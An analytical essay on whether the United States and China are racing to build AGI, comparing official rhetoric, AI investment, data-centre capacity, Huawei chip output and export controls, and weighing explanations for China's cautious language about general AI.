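Defenders of the race argue that the United States needs a lead to make AI safe, because somebody will build very powerful AI and a government that is comfortably ahead has time to test its systems and can set the terms for everyone else. Biden's memorandum linked leadership to safety in this way. Amadori and colleagues quote two fuller versions of the argument. In 2024 Amodei wrote that democracies with superior AI might turn it into a lasting advantage and produce an "eternal 1991", a world that stays as favourable to them as it was at the end of the Cold War. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed that the United States wait until it was clearly going to win decisively, then offer China a deal. China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology, and in return the United States would share its peaceful benefits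 and promise not to interfere in China's affairs.

Unlike the official texts, Aschenbrenner's proposal includes a point at which the race would end in a settlement. That settlement depends on China accepting the offer and on the United States still wanting to make it once it no longer had to.

Defenders of the race also make a technical argument, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe before rejecting the race. Researchers learn to align AI, or make it act as its designers intend, partly by studying the most capable systems, because results from weak models may not hold for strong ones. Strong models may also be able to do some of this research. If so, slowing AI would slow safety work too, and a country that fell behind would have less influence over how that work is done.

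Trump's officials seldom make this case. At a summit in India in February 2026, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, noted that Vice President Vance had tried a year earlier to refocus the discussion of AI "from safety to opportunity" (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). The administration's officials defend US leadership mostly on grounds of growth, security and jobs. These are respectable grounds, but they give the leading country no reason to use its lead to slow down.

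That is also a problem for the safety argument, because a lead helps safety only if the leader is willing to give it up. A country that is six months ahead can delay a model by about six months for extra tests before its rival catches up, but a president committed to "sustain and enhance" dominance could not allow the lead to disappear. By September 2026, according to Basu, Amodei had become the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing the most advanced AI.

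### The critics' reply

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri (2025), a law professor at Peking University, argues that politicians and companies use the race to excuse removing safety rules. He calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice" and disputes its three assumptions: that a lead lasts, that rules slow innovation, and that speed makes a country more secure. He notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. If a lead lasts only months, he argues, it does not justify giving up permanent safeguards. He adds that the race also gives rivals and terrorists better tools for cyberattacks and biological weapons, because the software spreads so easily.

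Defenders can answer his first point by noting that American companies still had the strongest models in late 2026, so a narrow lead can last, and that Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of only months could be decisive if AI begins to improve itself. But this reply works only if an intelligence explosion is near, in which case the danger of losing control is near too.

Abiri's claim about how politicians use the language is better supported. In Paris in February 2025, Vance warned that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry just as it was taking off. Trump invoked dominance in his December 2025 order telling the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In June 2026 he credited the American lead partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". "Progress at any cost" would still be an exaggeration, because the Action Plan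 included safety research and the Accord's controls, though voluntary, go further than anything Trump had asked of the companies in 2025. But he has consistently refused binding regulation that might slow the industry down.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made a similar complaint a week before the Accord in his newsletter, *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026). He described a RAND paper that sorts possible American strategies into seven types. Under dominance, the United States leads AI development and suppresses others. Under acceleration, it relies on markets and competition to produce safety as a by-product. Clark thought that current policy was mostly acceleration, like spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on its seatbelts, headlights or brakes. RAND recommended keeping the options open by investing in safety research, tools for verifying international agreements and plans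 for crises. Its aims were to secure American advantage and to ensure that humanity survives the transition to superintelligence with its agency intact, a goal that a country can share with its rivals.

Other strategies on RAND's list, such as developing superintelligence jointly with China or agreeing on a verified global halt, require cooperation. *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (The Star, October 2026) reported that Trump had turned down these calls despite progress at his summit with Xi.

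The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum analyse the choice between racing and cooperating as a game. In the version that supports racing, each country gets 3 points if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country then does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would score higher if neither raced than if both did. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this model underrates the danger. Suppose the risk of a hurried AGI escaping control cuts the lone racer's score from 4 to 2. Each country then does best by holding back if its rival holds back and racing if its rival races, so its choice depends on what it expects the other to do. They argue that the United States can influence China's choice through deterrence and offers of cooperation.

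The American case for racing to AGI depends heavily on the claim that China is racing too. Abiri quotes OpenAI's March 2025 submission to the White House, which warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". The warning fairly describes the State Council's 2017 goal of world-leading AI, but it does not mention AGI, for which no central Chinese plan has set a date.

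## Whether the words match what each country does

In official texts, China seems in no hurry to build AGI, and the United States wants to stay ahead of everyone. Spending and computing power are a useful check on these texts, because announcing a goal is easy, while a large data centre costs billions and is visible in satellite photographs.

### Who pays for the computers

The American companies Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. Chinese spending is much smaller, but the size of the gap depends on what one counts. The table uses Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* (September 2026); Goldman Sachs estimates relayed in Wallstreetcn's *AI大战* ("AI war"); figures reported in Stan (2026), *China’s AI financing gap*; and a building-by-building count in Everlyn, Patel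 and Schaabi (2026), *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*.

| Measure | United States | China | Ratio | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest technology companies' capital spending, 2026 | Over $750 billion (five companies) | About $100 billion (four companies) | 7.5 | Wallstreetcn |
| AI and data-centre investment, 2026 | About $800 billion | $139 billion | 5.8 | Rhodium Group |
| Private investment in AI, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | 23 | Stan |
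| Data-centre capacity, 2026 | 56 gigawatts | Over 24 gigawatts | 2.3 | Everlyn and colleagues |

The two countries look closest in data-centre capacity, but this is the weakest measure of strength in AI because it includes ordinary servers. Spending figures exaggerate the gap because, as Goldman Sachs points out, data centres cost much less to build in China.

The $650 billion is corporate money, some of it borrowed. Rhodium Group found that five large American companies raised a net $163 billion of debt in the first half of 2026. In China the state pays for more of the construction. Rhodium Group's survey of 13 companies includes the three state-owned telecom carriers, and Everlyn and colleagues find that state carriers own a third of the country's data-centre capacity. According to Goldman Sachs, planners intend to invest 2 trillion yuan in computing networks between 2026 and 2030, or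 about $60 billion a year. Some of that may pass through the carriers, so adding it to Rhodium Group's total could count the same money twice.

Private companies still seem to provide most of the money for Chinese AI. Goldman Sachs puts the total for Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu at $100 billion, and Rhodium Group puts the total for the whole sector at $139 billion. But Chinese AI companies rely heavily on bank loans, and the state owns the largest Chinese banks, so public and private money are harder to separate than in the United States.

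Rhodium Group expects state-led investment to stay focused on chips rather than on the laboratories that build the most advanced models. *China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) describes this division of labour with an official slogan, which says that the government builds the stage and enterprises put on the show. The government's part is to provide power stations, computing hubs in the poorer western provinces, trained engineers, and procurement rules that guarantee demand for domestic chips.

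### Seven percent of Colossus

Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is probably one of China's largest AI data centres. Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated its capacity in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, a study for the research group Epoch AI. They counted the cooling units visible in satellite images, worked out how much heat those units could remove, and inferred how much power the servers could use. They then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips filled the buildings. They left out one group of buildings because it had too few cooling towers for AI servers, which run far hotter than ordinary ones.

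Cottier and Bye estimate that Horinger's capacity is equivalent to 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. Their range is 36,000 to 141,000 chips, or 3 to 12 percent. They searched the main Chinese hubs and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Huawei's chips are the main constraint. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce roughly a twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia.

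Horinger is only part of China's computing power. The Russian site ServerNews, citing the South China Morning Post, reports that Chinese users will have remote access to foreign cloud chips equivalent to 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is 12 times Horinger's capacity. Zhipu, which trades abroad as Z.ai, has reportedly finished a one-gigawatt data centre that uses only Chinese chips and has switched on part of it (James, 2026, *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*).

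Even with these additions, China cannot win a contest of scale in 2026. That makes its modest language about AGI realistic, but being behind doesn't explain why officials chose that language, since in 2017 they admitted that China was behind and still announced that it would lead the world by 2030.

### Several races, or one

According to Brookings, American companies are spending on ever larger computing clusters in the hope of reaching AGI, while Chinese companies compete on efficiency, adoption and building AI into physical products. Alibaba's Qwen models can halve the memory they need by storing numbers less precisely, and China leads in downloads of open models. ByteDance and the phone maker ZTE have released a phone whose assistant can operate apps by itself, and Chinese companies are trying to make humanoid robots by the thousand.

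The picture fits the AI Plus programme well, but efficiency isn't a separate race, because a laboratory short of chips has to become efficient to reach the frontier. Fortune (2026) reports that Yutong Zhang, president of Moonshot AI, said her company "didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute" and so turned to fundamental research and efficiency.

In June 2026, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 became the first Chinese model to rank in the global top three on a major benchmark (Shen, 2026, *China's Zhipu AI sparks new 'DeepSeek moment' with cost-effective coding model*). In July, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which Fortune said appeared to be catching up with the best versions of Claude and ChatGPT.

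In September 2026 an article in The Wire China argued that these releases shocked only people who had misread Beijing's focus on deploying AI for economic growth as a sign that China was "not AGI-pilled", or not convinced that AGI is coming and matters above all else. A year earlier the same magazine had published an argument by Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke that China was not racing to AGI.

Both articles can be right, because they are partly about different actors. K3 and GLM-5.2 are strong evidence that Chinese laboratories care about the frontier. *China's Zhipu AI defies market slump with pursuit of AGI* (Jiang, 2026) reports that Zhipu tells investors it puts AGI before quick profits. The models are much weaker evidence about the leadership, which has still set no target for AGI.

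### Three explanations for the modest wording

Chinese leaders may want AI mainly for the economy. If so, we would expect the state to reward adoption, leave the pursuit of AGI to companies, and pass up some chances to speed up frontier research. Much of this has happened. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) reports that superiors assess regional leaders on jobs, growth in business and tax revenue, innovation and social stability. Helping local factories use AI improves a regional leader's record on several of these, while funding a long search for AGI helps only on innovation.

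The best evidence for this explanation is that Chinese officials restricted imports of Nvidia's H200 chips after the Trump administration relaxed its controls on them. They did so to protect the domestic chip industry, according to Brookings. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, calculated that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. A government in a hurry to reach AGI would hardly have restricted them. Rhodium Group found that access was easing by late summer 2026, so the restriction may not last.

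Some conduct fits the economic explanation less well. DeepSeek, whose founder calls AGI its destination, is now partly state-owned, and its value rests on the expectation of long-term state support. The Beijing city government praises Zhipu on its website as the first listed company in the world centred on AGI models (*Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Achieves Major Breakthrough*). But Graylin found that Chinese laboratories generally define AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one long-term goal among several. An official who wants AI for the economy could support AGI in that sense without believing that the first country to build it will dominate the others.

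The shortage of chips is the second explanation. If it were the main one, Chinese laboratories would use every chip they could get, and official language would grow bolder as supplies improved. The laboratories do behave this way. Graylin and colleagues write that the laboratories still train their most advanced models largely on Nvidia chips in other countries. But Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek has also pointed to money, saying, "We simply can't afford to train the largest models." Logan Wright, who co-wrote Rhodium Group's study, expects lack of money to be more decisive than lack of chips.

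Chip shortages explain official wording less well. The State Council's 2017 plan set no date for AGI either, and it came out five years before the broad American controls. Planners also announce goals before they have the means to reach them, as the goal of world leadership shows. The next five-year plan, due in 2031, will be a stronger test. If Huawei's chips have improved as planned by then and planners still propose only to "explore" AGI, the shortage will look like a poor explanation.

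The shortage is also less severe than the comparison with Colossus suggests. In *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, Cunningham (2026) estimated how much computing Moonshot needed to train K3. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 104 billion of them for each token. A standard rule estimates the calculations needed for training as six times the number of active parameters times the number of training tokens. Moonshot hasn't published the number of tokens, so Cunningham assumed 35 trillion, the figure for a Chinese model of similar design. The total comes to a little under a quarter of the 10²⁶ calculations at which President Biden's 2023 order required companies to report a training run.

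Cunningham estimates that 50,000 of Huawei's newest chips could finish that run in about 49 days, and the same number of Nvidia's GB300 chips in about five. The final run may use only a fifth of the computing that a new model requires, because developers first run many experiments. China could therefore probably build a model like K3 on its own chips, but slowly, at great expense, and not as often as American companies can.

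The third possibility is that Beijing is hiding its aims. If so, we would expect unusual secrecy, a few laboratories under tight state control, and large numbers of chips that outsiders can't account for. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) does not find the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. Moonshot and Zhipu let anyone download their best models, which they would be unlikely to do as part of a concealed national programme. Moonshot released K3 the day before Xi spoke in Shanghai. DigiChina's *Forum* on the speech calls the timing "seemingly coordinated", and if officials did arrange it, they wanted foreigners to notice.

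China also does not appear to be concentrating its chips on one laboratory. According to Cunningham, Liang told investors in a leaked conversation that DeepSeek had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei chips, which he thought equal to some 4,000 of Nvidia's. Horinger alone has about 113,000 Huawei chips, though most are of an older type. If the state had picked DeepSeek to win a race to AGI, it would probably have given it more chips.

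China could keep AI work secret, however. Published estimates of its total data-centre capacity differ fifteenfold, according to Everlyn and colleagues, and ByteDance, the biggest tenant, publishes no accounts in the United States because it has not listed there. Satellite images can show that a building is full of hot servers but not whose model is running on them. State ownership is also an ambiguous sign. Graylin reports that central and local governments are seeking shares in start-ups, which could be a first step towards control. But governments would also want shares if they only hoped to profit from a boom, and many start-ups resist because state shareholders would hurt them abroad.

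The first explanation fits the evidence best, though the second is also partly right. Chinese leaders want AI for growth and state power, and a shortage of money and chips makes it easy for them to leave the most expensive bets to others. There is little evidence of a hidden crash programme.

### What export controls changed

American export controls limit what China can build and have also changed its goals. Kristy Loke, writing with Graylin and colleagues, traces the change to 2018, when the first Trump administration imposed sanctions on the telecom companies ZTE and Huawei. Within weeks of the ZTE sanctions, Xi told leading scientists that China could not obtain, buy or beg for core technologies such as semiconductors. Officials then debated which parts of the supply chain to bring home.

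China's ambition to lead predates the controls, as the State Council had announced it a year earlier. But the controls made independence from foreign suppliers urgent, and the government and companies have both acted on it since. Yu describes procurement mandates and informal guidance that steer state-linked data centres away from Nvidia. ByteDance raised its 2026 capital budget by at least 25 percent and gave a larger share of it to domestic chips, partly in response to Beijing's call (Feng, 2026, *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom*). In September, Huawei shelved plans to sell its AI chips abroad because Chinese customers wanted more than it could make (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*).

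Whether the controls have worked depends on their purpose. Supporters can point to the gap between Chinese and foreign chipmakers. People who use Huawei's chips told Graylin that they were about two generations behind the leading foreign ones. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much advanced memory as its whole domestic supply in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. Critics reply that the controls have pushed Chinese engineers to develop workarounds that will remain after US policy changes. Graylin concludes that the policy is "working narrowly while losing ground more broadly".

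US export controls on chips make it harder for China to race to AGI, since such a race favors whoever has the most computing power. But they also give Beijing a reason to build a complete domestic chip industry, which it would need to join that race later. This would be a problem for an American government that wanted China's goals to stay limited, because the most effective way to slow China down also gives people inside China a strong argument for catching up.

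US conduct has not consistently matched US language either. The Trump administration allowed sales of the H200 to China, though a government set on dominance would presumably refuse to sell its rival good chips. Rendall and colleagues take this decision as a sign that Washington has not fully adopted a racing posture. In November 2026 the administration moved the other way, acting against Chinese companies that rent Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, Stan reports. US companies have raced more steadily than the government, and their spending does not depend on which of these policies is in force.

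### Can talk of a race start one?

In an October 2026 paper, Rendall and colleagues argue that in a race to superintelligence, the United States could lose, the rivalry could end in war, and people could lose control of the technology altogether. They also argue that China is not racing, "at any rate in public", but may feel compelled to start if the idea that a race is under way takes hold.

Rendall and colleagues base their argument on what international relations theorists call a security dilemma, in which one state's attempt to make itself safer frightens another into doing the same. If American officials say that whoever wins in AI will dominate the world, Chinese officials who believe them must assume that the United States means to dominate China, so they put more money into advanced AI. Americans see the spending and conclude that they were right about China. A race can start this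 way even if neither government wanted one. Rendall and colleagues add that much of the American talk comes from technology companies, which gain from it, and they compare this with earlier cases in which groups that stood to gain exaggerated a foreign threat.

Governments may respond to what rivals can do and pay little attention to their speeches. Events in July 2026 came close to a test of this, when Moonshot released K3 and Xi called for a symphony of international cooperation within two days of each other. On ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, a podcast recorded that week, the hosts discussed the model first, and Aqib Zakaria said that everyone in the American AI community was now "a little bit afraid". The friendly speech did little to offset the model's effect. Chinese leaders seem to react the same way. The Politburo first mentioned general AI five months after the release of ChatGPT, and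 Xi's warning about core technologies followed sanctions.

The timing also counts against the strongest version of the argument that American talk provokes a Chinese race to AGI. In 2017, before Trump made American leadership in AI official policy, the State Council called for China to seize the commanding heights of AI. The National People's Congress approved the five-year plan in March 2026, more than a year after Trump's order on dominance and the call for a Manhattan Project, but the plan's goal for general AI was only to explore paths to it. No public Chinese plan had yet set out a race to AGI.

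But the objection assumes that a government can see what its rival is able to do. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI, unlike planes or missiles, "escapes easy counting". Officials therefore have to guess a rival's strength, and what the rival says about its goals will affect the guess. Speeches also affect how a rival interprets an action. If American officials had presented the chip controls as a narrow measure against Chinese weapons, Beijing could have hoped to satisfy them. But Sullivan had called for as large a lead as possible, a goal that no Chinese concession could meet.

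Race talk therefore matters most when a government also acts on it, and changing the language alone may do little to calm the rivalry. Chinese officials would have little reason to believe a gentler American speech if chip controls stayed the same, and Americans gave Xi's symphony metaphor little credit in the week that K3 appeared. Rendall and colleagues suggest that sharing research on making AI safe would be a more convincing signal. The United States did something similar in the Cold War when it gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

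### What published texts can't show

Chinese leaders debate policy in private, so their published texts can leave out a good deal. In July 2026, Reuters and the *Financial Times* reported that officials were considering restricting foreign access to China's most capable models. But the heads of Chinese laboratories told Graylin that they were under no pressure to stop publishing theirs. He gives three possible explanations: the laboratories did not know yet, officials disagreed among themselves, or the planned restriction was narrower than it sounded. Each implies a different Chinese strategy, and no public text shows which is correct.

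Stock phrases aren't conclusive evidence either, because the same words can serve different purposes. When Xi says that AI must stay under human control, Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) takes him to mean, in effect, control by party bodies such as the internet regulator. Specialists at the same Shanghai conference also disagreed. Graylin concluded that Chinese regulators care mainly about political content and that proposals about losing control of AI would make no progress, while Triolo called Xi's remarks on safety groundbreaking.

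Each country's actions help show its goals, but most actions in AI are ambiguous too. The owner of a cluster of 50,000 chips can use it to answer customers' questions or train a more powerful model, and can switch between the two without a new building. A state stake in DeepSeek could be an investment, a subsidy or a means of control. Only a few actions would be hard to explain in more than one way. If Beijing sent most of its best chips to a single laboratory, stopped its companies from publishing models and barred their researchers from discussing their work, it would be difficult to argue that its goals were economic, whatever the next five-year plan said about AGI.
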